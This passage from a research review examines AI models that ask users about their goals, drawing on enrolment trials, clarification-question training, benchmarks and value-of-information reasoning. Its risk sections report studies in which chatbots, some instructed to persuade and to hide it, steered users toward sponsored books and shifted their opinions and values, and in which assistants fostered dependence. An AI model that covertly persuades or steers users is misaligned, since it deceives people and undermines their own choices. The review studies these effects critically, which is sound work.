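These universities chose who would get messages and let students opt out. Bergman, Lasky-Fink and Rogers (2020), in *Simplification and Defaults Affect Adoption and Impact of Technology*, measured how much this kind of default matters. They studied a free service at 12 middle and high schools in Washington, D.C., that texted parents each week if their child had missed a class, had not handed in work or had a grade below 70%.

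The trial randomly divided 6,976 pupils into four groups. One group's parents heard nothing about the service. The standard group's parents got a text telling them to sign up on a website, and to get a password from the school if they did not have one. The simplified group's parents could join by replying "START". The schools enrolled the last group's parents automatically and told them they could leave by replying "STOP". The table covers about two-thirds of parents, those who had a working mobile number.

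| How parents joined | Parents with a mobile | Enrolled | Uptake | Child's average grade beforehand (out of 4) | Parent had used the school website before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard sign-up | 526 | 4 | 0.8% | 2.41 | 100% |
| Simplified sign-up | 558 | 63 | 11.3% | 2.14 | 40% |
| Automatic enrolment | 1,790 | 1,697 | 94.8% | 1.89 | 31% |

Almost nine in ten parents did not send the one-word reply needed to sign up, either because it was too much effort or because they did not want the service. Those who did sign up were more likely to have already used the school's website. Their children also tended to have better grades, although with so few parents that difference could be chance. Bergman and colleagues warn that schemes people have to join could widen the gaps that schools want to close.

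The simplified sign-up gives a rough idea of the size of this effect. If 31% of the parents in that group had used the website before, as in the automatic group, then about 14% of those parents joined, compared with about 10% of the others. Automatic enrolment leaves almost no room for such a difference, because it enrols nearly everyone without requiring any initiative.

Parents still had to read the texts and act on them, and many seem to have done so. Across all pupils in the automatic group, including those whose parents had no working mobile, average grades rose by about 0.05 points. These pupils also failed about 0.2 fewer courses each, compared with an average of 2.4 failed courses per semester without the service. Pupils in the two sign-up groups did not clearly benefit, which is to be expected because so few parents had joined.

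Pupils who had been below the median for their grade gained more than the average pupil, failing about 0.34 fewer courses. In Sierra Leone, by contrast, giving every pupil the Gemini tutor helped the stronger ones most. The results probably differ because the alerts went out only when a pupil was falling behind, so the families of weaker pupils got more of them, and because a parent doesn't need to know mathematics to ask about missing homework.

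High enrolment does not prove that parents wanted the service. After the school year, the researchers texted parents to ask whether they wanted a similar service the next year. About 16% of the automatic group replied "YES", compared with 11% of the standard group. Having had the alerts seems to have made parents somewhat keener. But the great majority of those who had stayed in the scheme did not ask to continue. They may not have cared, or they may not have got round to replying.

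School leaders greatly underestimate how much the enrolment method affects uptake. Bergman and colleagues asked 130 school and district leaders to guess the uptake under each method. On average, they guessed about 40 percentage points too high for the two kinds of sign-up and 29 points too low for automatic enrolment. Of those whose districts already had such a service, 79% made parents sign up.

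### Campaigns that changed nothing

Schemes that contact people first often fail. *Nudging at scale* (Bird, Castleman and colleagues, 2021) reports randomised trials of two campaigns, one national and one in a single state, that encouraged students to apply for financial aid. The campaigns reached more than 800,000 students and copied several features of smaller schemes that had worked, but they had no effect on whether students received aid or went to college.

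Four differences could explain why Pounce did better. One is who sent the messages. The large campaigns came from central organisations that students had no connection with, whereas Pounce texted on behalf of a university that had just admitted them. Page and colleagues cite two experiments by Avery and colleagues in which messages from a student's own school counsellor worked better than messages from a distant body such as the College Board, which runs the SAT. This is the most direct evidence that the sender matters, although a counsellor also knows more about the student.

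The next step also has to be specific. The best evidence comes from Georgia State, where one chatbot prompted the same students to do different tasks, and they responded to the urgent and required ones. But a specific step is not enough. The large campaigns asked students to fill in an aid form, which is also specific, and still failed.

Messages can also draw on a person's records. Pounce did not remind people about forms they had already sent, and the Washington alerts named the child, the course and the number of missing assignments. Central organisations usually find it harder to tailor messages this way. No trial here compared tailored messages with general ones, so the benefit of tailoring remains a reasonable guess.

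The evidence that two-way exchange helps is weaker. The parent alerts worked although parents did little more than read them. In the course trial, about half the students never texted back, and at Northridge only about 5% replied to a typical message that invited an answer. Students who replied to the course chatbot got better grades, about 80 compared with 71, but students chose whether to reply, and keener students probably replied more. Getting answers may still matter a great deal to the few people who are stuck on something unusual.

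Page and colleagues present the first three differences as hypotheses for others to test. The successful chatbot trials are also not fully independent of one another, because they all used software from one company, Mainstay, and Lindsay Page of Brown University worked on each.

### Older chatbots and known goals

Every chatbot in these trials picked its replies from answers that staff had written or approved. Northridge preferred this to generative AI because it wanted to control what students were told and was concerned about invented answers and private data. Most of the benefit seems to have come from timely, relevant messages, which did not depend on clever replies, so better conversation alone might add little, even though a current assistant could handle far more questions.

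Evidence from recent AI tutors suggests the same. Pupils did not write more when Khanmigo opened automatically, while NUMI, which responded to a particular mistake, did somewhat better.

All these schemes also started with a goal for the people they contacted. Georgia State knew that a student had accepted a place, and the course chatbot had a record of which assignments the student had to hand in. Parents had not asked for alerts, but a school can safely assume that they want their children to pass. Pounce's results for uncommitted students illustrate how much this matters, since a list of steps towards enrolling at Georgia State is little use to someone who has not decided to go there. A general-purpose assistant has no admissions record to consult, so it would first have to find out what its user wants, unless they had already said.

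## How an assistant can ask people about their goals

People leave a lot out when they ask an assistant for something. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5,000 real requests to a commercial AI assistant and found that more than half lacked critical information.

### Why requests are vague

Someone who needs a speech for a friend's retirement party may type only "Write a toast for Taylor". Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues use this example in *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* (2023) to explain why people get disappointing results. The assistant will write something, but it cannot know that Taylor is a best friend who plays golf, or that the speech should be warm, funny and about five minutes long.

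"Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning" uses the term "gulf of envisioning" for the distance between what a person has in mind and a request that would get a good result, and divides it into three gaps. The capability gap is not knowing how to turn a goal into a task the system can do. A calculator's buttons show what it is for, but an empty text box gives few clues. The instruction gap is the difficulty of wording a request so that the system interprets it correctly. The intentionality gap is the difficulty of judging the reply. People who ask for a speech without planning it have nothing of their own to compare the draft with, so they struggle to say how it could be better. They may also fixate on the first draft and never consider a different kind of speech.

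This argument comes from psychology and design research, not an experiment. In *Why Johnny Can't Prompt*, Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues (2023) observed the difficulty directly by having people without AI expertise write instructions for a chatbot. Participants tried things haphazardly, drew broad conclusions from single successes or failures, and expected the chatbot to take instructions as a person would.

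Models have since become much better at following loosely worded instructions, so the instruction gap has probably shrunk. The other two gaps depend more on what users know and want. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the gulf as a core challenge.

The person in the example knows they have a speech to write, but a hesitant user may not have identified a task yet, or may not realise that an assistant could help with it.

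### Asking before acting

An assistant can question users about their goals before helping them, which is called goal elicitation. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) introduces a method for this called generative active task elicitation, or GATE. The researchers tell a language model its task, such as recommending articles, and instruct it to ask questions that are informative but easy to answer. The model chooses each new question based on all the user's answers so far. When time runs out, the model uses the whole conversation to predict what the user would want in new cases.

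Researchers tested GATE with 388 people and GPT-4 on three subjects: which online articles a person would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a website should accept as valid. Some people spent five minutes judging examples that the model had invented, such as an article about yoga and mental health. Others spent the five minutes answering either yes-or-no questions or open-ended ones. For comparison, another group wrote a short paragraph describing their preferences, as they would in a prompt.

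Everyone then judged a set of new cases, and the researchers checked how well the model had predicted their answers. If the model gave an 80% chance that a person would say yes, it scored 0.8 if they did and 0.2 if they said no.

Asking people questions usually worked better than having them write a paragraph. It led to better final predictions in six of ten comparisons, and it did better in seven of ten on a measure that also rewarded learning the preferences quickly. Yes-or-no questions beat the paragraph on all three subjects. But with only 20 to 30 people for each combination of subject and method, the differences were statistically significant in only some of the comparisons about articles and email addresses, and in none of those about the bread.

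The email task shows how poorly people can know their own preferences. One participant wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one that ended in ".edu". The model's predictions were slightly worse with the paragraphs participants wrote about email addresses than with no information, although the difference could be chance.

People generally found answering questions no more mentally demanding than writing a paragraph, and often less, especially when they only had to say yes or no or judge an example. This is encouraging for hesitant users, because recognising what you want is easier than describing it. The topic roadmap in the Texas experiment may have helped novices for the same reason. The questions also did not noticeably change what people wanted, at least within five minutes.

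But the researchers had already chosen the subject, and they paid people to take part. GATE is good evidence that questions help people spell out their preferences about a task they are given. It does not show that questions can help people find a goal, or that people would answer them without being paid.

### Training models to ask useful questions

GATE only needs an instruction to ask questions, which is not always enough. The Kenyan business adviser was also instructed to ask questions, but it seldom did in its published conversations.

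Training may be part of the reason assistants guess instead of asking. Developers commonly train assistants on people's ratings of replies, and the raters usually see only the next reply. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suggest that raters therefore prefer a complete answer based on a guess to a question that would have led to a better answer one turn later.

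One training method changes the basis for rating a model's question. A simulated user answers the question, the model replies again, and the rating depends on whether that second reply is what the user wanted. When asking and answering directly work equally well, the direct answer is rated higher, which discourages needless questions. Models trained this way scored 4–5% higher on a measure of how well their answers matched what different users meant. They also became about 3% more accurate in deciding when to ask.

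*STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024) builds on GATE more directly, using three language models. One plays a person with a hidden background, such as a vegetarian who asks for a pasta recipe. Another is given the background and writes an ideal reply. The third, the model in training, is given only the request and has to ask questions. The researchers simulate ten conversations for each request and keep the one whose questions make the ideal reply most likely. They then train the model on the conversations they kept and repeat the process.

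After two rounds of training, a judge preferred the model's replies to the original model's on 72% of tasks. The researchers also trained the model on its own earlier replies, because without this it got better at asking questions but worse at answering.

Later methods try to teach assistants both when to ask and what to ask. *SpeakRL* (2025) uses 25,000 synthetic conversations and reports that more tasks succeeded, with shorter conversations. CIGAsk, the method in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026), rewards questions for the information they bring in and adds a bonus for asking when a request is ambiguous. The information reward alone produced useful questions but too few, while the bonus alone produced more questions but less useful ones.

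Zhang, Bao and colleagues took 4,930 detailed, real requests and removed information from them step by step. A request for a five-point summary of an article's economic implications, for example, became "Help me work on this article". A simulated user revealed a missing detail only if the model asked about it. Because the researchers knew what they had removed, they could count how much of it a model's questions recovered.

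Their training method scores each question separately instead of waiting until the conversation ends. A question earns points for the details it reveals immediately and for how good the final answer is likely to be after it, and loses points if it reveals nothing. The trained model asked for missing information on more than 88% of the vague requests and did not ask too much when a request was complete. It also did better than the same model with an instruction to ask.

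All this training relied on simulated users. A simulated user does not get bored, feel foolish or close the app, so a model could learn to ask questions that work well in simulation but put real people off.

An assistant can also avoid asking questions. In *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, Saparina and Lapata (2025) trained models to list the possible meanings of a request in one reply, with an answer for each. A user who dislikes being questioned only has to pick one. This works better for a request with two or three possible meanings than for one like "help me with money", which could mean many things.

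### When a question is worth asking

Decision theorists worked out in the 1960s how to put a value on information. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply the idea to AI agents. An agent that does not know what the user wants can still estimate how likely each possible goal is and how much each action would be worth if that were the goal. The rule for asking is then:

ask if (expected value of the best action after the answer) − (value of the best action now) > cost of asking.

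To find the value of acting now, the agent multiplies each action's value under each goal by the probability of that goal, adds the results for each action, and picks the action with the highest total. It repeats this for each answer the user might give and averages the highest totals, weighted by how likely each answer is. Asking takes the user's time and effort, which counts against it.

The rule excludes questions whose answers would change nothing, which *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) points out cannot have any information value. For example, a travel agent gains nothing by asking whether you prefer the window if only aisle seats are left. The rule also accounts for the stakes. In Dong and colleagues' tests, a correct medical diagnosis was worth ten times as much as correctly guessing an animal, so a question could be worth asking about an illness but not about an animal. Across these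 two tasks and two others, choosing a flight and shopping online, the rule did at least as well as the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 comparisons.

Suppose a user types "help me with my CV", and the assistant thinks there is a 60% chance that they want a new job and a 40% chance that they want a place on a course. Helping with the right goal is worth 10 and helping with the wrong one is worth 0. If the assistant guesses that the user wants a job, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6. If it asks, it will certainly help with the right goal, which is worth 10, so the user's answer adds 4. If the inconvenience of asking subtracts 1, asking is still worth 9, which is more than guessing.

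The user might also give up when asked a question. Suppose this happens with probability q, and that a user who gives up gains nothing but still loses 1 for reading the question. Asking is then worth 10(1 − q) − 1, which is more than guessing is worth only if q is below 0.3.

The assistant could also write the CV for a job application and then ask whether that is what the user needs it for. Users who ignore the question still have a 60% chance of getting what they wanted, and those who answer get the right version. If a fraction q of users ignore the question, the expected value of this approach is 6q + 10(1 − q) − 1, or 9 − 4q.

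| Chance that the user gives up (q) | Guess | Ask first | Guess, then ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| 0.1 | 6 | 8 | 8.6 |
| 0.3 | 6 | 6 | 7.8 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 | 7 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 1 | 5.8 |

Guessing and then asking is never worse than asking first in this example, and it beats a plain guess until q reaches 0.75. But it only works when a wrong guess does little harm, so an assistant should ask where the user wants to go before booking a flight.

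Asking everyone first could also widen the gap between confident and hesitant users. Suppose half of users are confident, with a 5% chance of giving up, and half are hesitant, with a 50% chance. Asking is worth 8.5 to the confident users and 4 to the hesitant ones, an average of 6.25. Guessing is worth 6 to both groups, so a developer who looked only at the average would make the assistant ask everyone. The confident users would gain 2.5 and the hesitant ones would lose 2.

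However, hesitant users may also make vaguer requests, which makes guesses less likely to be right. If the assistant had to choose between five equally likely goals, a guess would be worth only 2. A single question that identified the goal would then be worth asking first as long as q was below 0.7.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) adapts the rule for users who can correct the assistant after it acts. On simulated household tasks, the method satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences with about a fifth as many questions as a model specially trained to ask, which satisfied 44%. When simulated users could easily correct the assistant's answers, the method often calculated that asking first would add no benefit.

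In their model, everyone who gets a question answers it, which amounts to setting q at zero. Real people don't always answer, as the low reply rate among Northridge students showed. Those students had not asked for anything, and someone who has just typed a request is much more likely to answer. Whether the assistant should ask depends heavily on how much more likely.

### How often assistants ask

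*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 assistants on 500 simulated requests that each lacked crucial information. An AI model marked the replies out of ten, taking off points for faults such as not asking a question or asking one that was too general. The average score was 12.8% of the maximum, and twelve assistants scored under 10%. The exception was the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 66.9%. Its score dropped with almost any addition to the request, even a word limit.

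The score reflects a judgement that asking is generally better for users. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that experienced users may know their request is ambiguous and still prefer a quick answer based on assumptions.

Assistants seldom ask for clarification, even when they can recognise that a question is ambiguous. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models 1,000 questions, 575 of them ambiguous, such as "Who was the president?" with no year. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised the ambiguous ones, often 60–80% of the time. When given the questions to answer, no model asked for clarification in more than about 5% of its replies. But many models also labelled clear questions as ambiguous, so an assistant that asked whenever it suspected ambiguity would ask far too often. The models were also old, and the newest was GPT-4.1.

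Tests of newer models have had more mixed results. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave three models office tasks with missing information and a tool for asking the user questions. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of 100 sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, the first question came about halfway through the work, when an agent may already have done a lot based on a wrong assumption.

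*ClarifyCodeBench* (2026) tested models on ambiguous programming tasks, and nearly all of them asked fewer questions than the tasks required. Gemini 2.5 Flash asked more than other models, but many of its questions missed the main ambiguity. Letting a model reason for longer did not make it ask more questions, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that models asked fewer as their reasoning effort increased.

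The most recent results are the least encouraging. Zhang, Bao and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found that the models asked a follow-up question on fewer than 11% of real requests that lacked critical information. Larger models did not ask noticeably more often than smaller ones.

The percentages are not directly comparable because the tests use different tasks and count different things. An agent with a special tool for questions may ask more than a chatbot. Still, in most of these tests the assistants usually guessed instead of asking. Guessing does not always hurt hesitant users, as the CV example shows, but when the guess is wrong, they have to notice and say so.

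### Assistants that start the exchange

All these assistants wait for a request before they ask anything. Proactive assistants start the exchange themselves, and they are convenient to test in programming because the software can monitor what the user is doing.

*Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (2026) reports a five-day field study of a coding assistant that offered help when a developer wrote an ambiguous request, rejected an edit the AI had proposed, or committed changes (saved finished work to the project's history). Developers could accept the offer, dismiss it or ignore it.

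The assistant stepped in 229 times, 155 of them at commits. Developers took up 52% of the offers at commits, the highest rate of the three, and this stayed steady over the five days. They often found offers during focused work disruptive. The researchers suggest that people who have just finished something are already in the mood to review it, so switching attention is easier for them.

The school tutors fit this pattern, because NUMI, which spoke up after a mistake, did somewhat better than Khanmigo, which opened on every exercise page. These results suggest that timing matters more than simply starting the conversation, although none of the studies compared different timings in a randomized trial. The field study measured whether developers accepted help, not whether their code improved. Professional developers also have work to do whether or not an assistant speaks to them.

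Consumer products have started to do something similar. OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Pulse in September 2025, first as a phone preview for subscribers to its expensive Pro plan. Pulse did research overnight, using a person's past chats, their feedback and any connected apps, such as a calendar, and gave them a set of short updates the next morning.

With a product like this, people don't need to think of a question each day, but it relies on information that active users have already supplied. Someone who has asked ChatGPT about marathon training for weeks may wake up to a useful running plan. The product has little information about someone who has hardly used ChatGPT, unless it also asks what they would like help with. It also launched on the most expensive plan, so the first people to get it were probably among the most enthusiastic users.

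### Evidence on hesitant users

Few of these studies could have measured the effect on hesitant users separately, because most of their users were computer programs that answered whatever the assistant asked. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* lists this as a limitation of its training method, which nobody has tested with human replies. GATE's participants were people, but they were paid to answer questions for five minutes.

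*Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025) comes closer, although its users are also simulated. They normally give a short request and leave the assistant to discover the rest. For text summarisation, the researchers also tried active users, who volunteered preferences such as wanting a shorter summary. Success rates were much higher with the active users, often approaching 100%.

The assistants could therefore do the job once they knew what the user wanted, and much of the difference came from how much the user volunteered. The researchers consider the active users unrealistic, since people seldom stay that engaged or know their own preferences that well. If so, the results for the passive users better reflect what most people get from an assistant that asks too little.

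In the first study in *Elicitive User Interfaces* (2026), participants' responses to being asked about their preferences varied more from person to person than from task to task. Three of them then used the system for three more days, but three people are too few to show who likes which kind of question. *Let Me Clarify* (2026) adds that a request can be ambiguous coming from one person and clear coming from another, so an assistant has to judge for each user when to ask.

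To measure the effect on hesitant users, a trial would first have to record how often people start things or ask for help without prompting. It could then randomly assign them an assistant that waits, one that asks first, or one that guesses and then asks. It would also have to count the people who close the app when a question appears, since a simulation leaves them out.

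## The risks of an assistant that asks first

An assistant that asks people what they want can change what they go on to want. Hesitant users are probably the most exposed, since they are the least likely to have an answer ready.

### How a question can supply the goal

Researchers on judgement and consumer choice have argued since the 1990s that people often have no settled preference before they are asked about it. They form one while answering, using whatever the conversation brings to mind. Researchers call this preference construction.

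In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) asked 25 people to imagine buying a sweater, then asked them about ten features in turn, such as price, neckline and material. Participants could state a preference, or say they were unsure and ask for examples or a technical explanation. All 25 needed examples or an explanation for at least one feature. They could then state a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after getting an explanation.

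Somebody who had no view on viscose until the assistant explained it may end up with a preference they are happy with, but the assistant chose which fabrics to mention and what to say about them. The same can happen with larger goals. If a person wants to do something with their evenings and the assistant asks whether they would rather learn a language or start a small business, it has left out other options, such as joining a choir or seeing more of their brother.

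The wording of a question can also plant a false belief. *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024) reports an experiment on witness interviews. When a generative chatbot asked misleading questions, 36.4% of responses were false memories, compared with 26.8% for a chatbot with a fixed script and 21.6% for a written survey. A week later the rate for the generative chatbot was almost the same. The researchers set out to mislead people, so the experiment is weak evidence about the questions assistants ordinarily ask, but it suggests that leading questions mislead people more in a conversation than on a form.

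An assistant that guesses instead of asking can still shape people's goals. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (2026) traced where the requirements came from when people worked on tasks with an assistant. After users had set their first requirements, the assistant indirectly influenced a growing share of the ones they added. In 60% of those cases, the user noticed something to add or change after seeing what the assistant had produced, such as a draft. People may well be glad that a draft showed them what they wanted.

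### Suggestions that shift opinions

The best evidence of steering comes from writing assistants. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote without help. The others saw suggestions from GPT-3, which the researchers had instructed to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad. Participants were not told about these instructions.

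People with an assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue the assistant's side. Their answers to a later survey also shifted, by about 0.2 standard deviations in each direction. Among those whose assistant favoured social media, 45% said it was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group.

Laziness explains only part of this influence. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences entirely by themselves, and the assistant also influenced people who spent four to six minutes on a five-sentence post. Even among participants whose views the assistant contradicted, only 30% noticed that its suggestions were unbalanced.

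Mor Naaman of Cornell University, who worked on that experiment, and his colleagues have since run a larger version with more than 2,500 people and topics such as the death penalty. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, participants who saw biased suggestions moved almost half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale, including people who accepted none of the suggested text. Naaman's team also warned people, before or afterwards, that the AI was biased, but Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write* quotes him as saying that "nothing helped".

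In both studies, the researchers told the AI which side to take. An assistant that asks about goals would normally be told to stay neutral, and *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) examines that case. Its 200 participants, all American adults, wrote advice on three real dilemmas, one of which was whether to take a better-paid job in another city or stay in one that the person and their partner both liked. After each dilemma, participants filled in a questionnaire about their values. Before writing about the second, 150 of them discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions to support their reasoning and never to recommend anything. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written text that restated the considerations in the dilemma.

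Compared with the readers, people who chatted shifted their priorities towards personal interests and away from social ones, by 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale (0.37 to 0.51 SD). Most of the change came from higher ratings for self-enhancement, which covers values such as achievement and power. The shift was in roughly the same direction for all three assistants. By the third dilemma, which nobody discussed with an AI, the difference had almost disappeared.

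The chats took nearly four minutes longer than the reading, so extra thinking time may explain some of the shift. Participants did not become detectably more alike in their values or advice. Even a change that fades within one task can matter, because people sometimes act before it fades, for example by signing up for a course or sending a difficult message straight after the chat. The effects of deliberate persuasion seem to last longer. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Teng and colleagues in which five minutes with a chatbot instructed to shift people's moral judgements had effects that lasted two weeks.

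Friends, teachers and career advisers also influence people's goals, and few people think they should stop asking questions. But different friends favor different goals. If millions of people talk to the same few assistants, a small bias in the assistants' questions could have a large combined effect.

### Dependence

People get less practice at starting things on their own if an assistant prompts them every time. At Georgia State, students who got reminders from a course chatbot did no better in their other courses. This is only weak evidence of the risk, because it shows that the reminders failed to build initiative, not that prompting reduces it.

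Help with setting goals may not build the habit of acting on them. *Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots* (2026) describes a randomised experiment with 543 people. Guidance and feedback from a chatbot improved their goals and plans, but did not make them more committed to the goals or more inclined to act on the plans.

The largest study of how assistants might weaken people's control over their lives is *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by Anthropic researchers. They used Claude to rate 1.5 million of its own conversations from one week in December 2025. The researchers call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are false, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions conflict with their values. Because transcripts seldom show what someone truly values or does next,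 the ratings mainly measure a conversation's potential to have these effects.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the AI might severely distort someone's picture of reality, made up 0.076% of conversations. If people have 100 million conversations with a chatbot each day, that would still be 76,000. Moderate or severe risk of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those on health, but in less than 1% of those on software.

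Users mostly asked for this kind of help. They wanted to know whether a partner was manipulative or exactly what to text back, and the assistant told them. Some later wrote that they regretted sending a message because "it wasn't me". Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower them, though less often when there were signs that they had acted against their own values. A company that trains its assistant on such ratings would therefore get little warning of the harm.

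These findings support asking about goals as much as they count against it. The problems came mainly from the assistant giving verdicts to people who wanted them. The researchers rated replies to questions about values as harmless when they helped users clarify their own values. But some users already consulted Claude compulsively, even about whether to shower or eat first, and an assistant that also started conversations could make that worse. The study looked at single conversations with one company's product, so it cannot show whether anyone became more dependent over time.

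Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) give a more hopeful picture in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*. Between April and July 2025, they studied 51 people in New York, Berlin and Singapore through video diaries and long interviews in homes and offices. They recruited nearly all of them as daily users of AI chatbots. Participants most often said that using AI had made them more able to shape their own lives. The parent of an autistic boy in Singapore, for example, had not known what to ask the clinicians but could now judge whether they were any good.

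People with unpredictable lives and little support reported the largest gains. People with little confidence in their own judgement fared less well and tended to defer to the AI. One woman kept revising the same work email with it, then blamed herself for the wasted time. She is probably the closest the study has to a hesitant user, although she used AI every day. Many participants also feared losing skills, and one man had to stop himself from asking a chatbot to do a simple sum.

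The two studies are compatible, because one rated transcripts and the other recorded how people felt. Beacock and colleagues warn that some of the gains may be illusory or come with a loss of abilities that people need later. Google, which sells its own assistant, funded the work. The sample also leaves out anyone who tried a chatbot and gave up.

### Commercial motive

A company that earns money from advertising or from time spent in its app gains when its assistant starts a conversation, whether or not the user benefits. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) measured how much an assistant can influence a sale. They asked 2,012 frequent e-book readers to choose a book to keep, using either a search page or a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored.

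The last column of the table is a detection score, which is the share of the books a person named as promoted that really were promoted. Anyone who noticed nothing scored zero.

| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot instructed to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
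| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot instructed to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Chance alone would give 20%. Moving from search to chat made no significant difference, so the danger comes from the instruction to persuade. The labels and the warning had no statistically significant effect on choices.

Participants could swap their book for a dollar. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, only about 5 percentage points fewer people in the persuasion groups chose to keep theirs. The chatbot may have created a real preference, or participants may have found one novel much like another. People may resist persuasion more when the choice matters more, as with a loan or a degree. But an assistant that has first asked about someone's money worries and ambitions knows much more about how to persuade them than a chatbot does when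 someone comes to it to pick a book.

Being useful is partly in a firm's interest, particularly if it depends on subscriptions, but the thumbs-up ratings for Claude suggest that customers sometimes like what harms them. Public bodies have motives too. Georgia State's chatbot helped students through the paperwork, and some of the extra students the university enrolled would otherwise have gone to a two-year college.

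### Privacy

A useful answer to "What would you like to change?" may involve debt, illness or a failing marriage. Beacock and colleagues found that people in unstable circumstances set fewer limits on discussing sensitive subjects with AI. One American woman discussed her grief, diet, relationship and trouble at work with the same chatbot, which had replaced a friend as her main confidant. Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability in about one in 300 conversations.

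These people had volunteered the information. It is unknown whether hesitant users would disclose more than others if an assistant asked. People who rarely start things may also rarely refuse, and the low opt-out rates for university chatbots are slight evidence of this.

An assistant can reduce the problem by asking about the task instead of the person. To help with a CV, it needs to know whether the CV is for a job or a course, but not why the user left their last job. The rule that a question's benefits must outweigh its drawbacks can account for this risk if the drawbacks include the harm that would follow if the answer leaked or an advertiser used it.

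### Mistaking a choice for hesitation

People have good reasons not to use an assistant. Their employer may forbid it, or they may like doing the work themselves. One young man whom Beacock and colleagues interviewed in Singapore used AI only to look things up. He said that he had always felt in control of his career and friendships, and that AI had nothing to do with it. A program with only his chat history might misclassify him as someone who needed encouragement.

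If 20 of every 100 users are hesitant, a system that detects 80% of them but also flags 20% of everyone else would flag 16 hesitant users and 16 others, so it would be wrong about half the users it flagged. If Bandura is right that people act when they believe they can succeed, software that treats them as unable to choose a goal could also weaken that belief. Initiative depends so much on the situation that a label is likely to be out of date by the next task. An assistant could avoid labels by making the same offer to everybody.

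### Waiting also favours someone

An assistant that waits for instructions also has risks, because it favors people who already know what to ask. When schools in Washington let parents sign up for text alerts, few did, and those who did were more likely to be already using the school's website. In Calarco's study, teachers who waited for questions gave more help to middle-class pupils, regardless of their intentions. When an assistant waits, the first suggestion a person gets may also come from someone else, such as an advertiser.

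The argument shows that no default is neutral, but not that every kind of asking is better than silence. People who get nothing from a silent assistant miss out on a benefit, while people whom an assistant steers or wears down may end up worse off than before, without having chosen to take part. That difference justifies an offer of help that is easy to turn down, but not repeated prompting or suggestions designed to persuade.

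### What the rules say

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans certain uses of AI. One ban covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. Another covers systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability or their social or economic situation. Both apply only where the AI causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

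An assistant that picked out people in debt and started conversations to sell them ruinous loans would probably break these rules. A chatbot that talked someone into a sponsored novel probably would not, because the harm is too small. The neutral assistants that shifted people's priorities by accident probably would not either. The article therefore sets only a minimum standard, and most of what could go wrong with an assistant that asks first would not violate it.

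OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, forbids the assistant to steer users to pursue its own agenda, and counts selective emphasis as steering. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says that the model should respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives and should not encourage reliance that a person would not endorse on reflection. Someone who wants a piece of code may be happy never to learn how to write it, but someone who has said they want to improve should get a different kind of help.

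That last test suits hesitant users well because it depends on what the person wants rather than how often they use the tool. It also requires the assistant to find out what the person wants. But companies can rewrite these documents, and a written rule does not guarantee that an assistant will follow it. The three assistants in Rahman and colleagues' experiment were explicitly instructed not to promote any values, and priorities still shifted.

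### Which safeguards would help

Strict opt-in best protects privacy and choice, but it would exclude most of the people the assistant is supposed to reach. In Washington, about 11% of parents joined by replying to a text, compared with 95% under automatic enrolment. As a compromise, the assistant could make a single offer when somebody first opens it, and start later conversations only if they accept.

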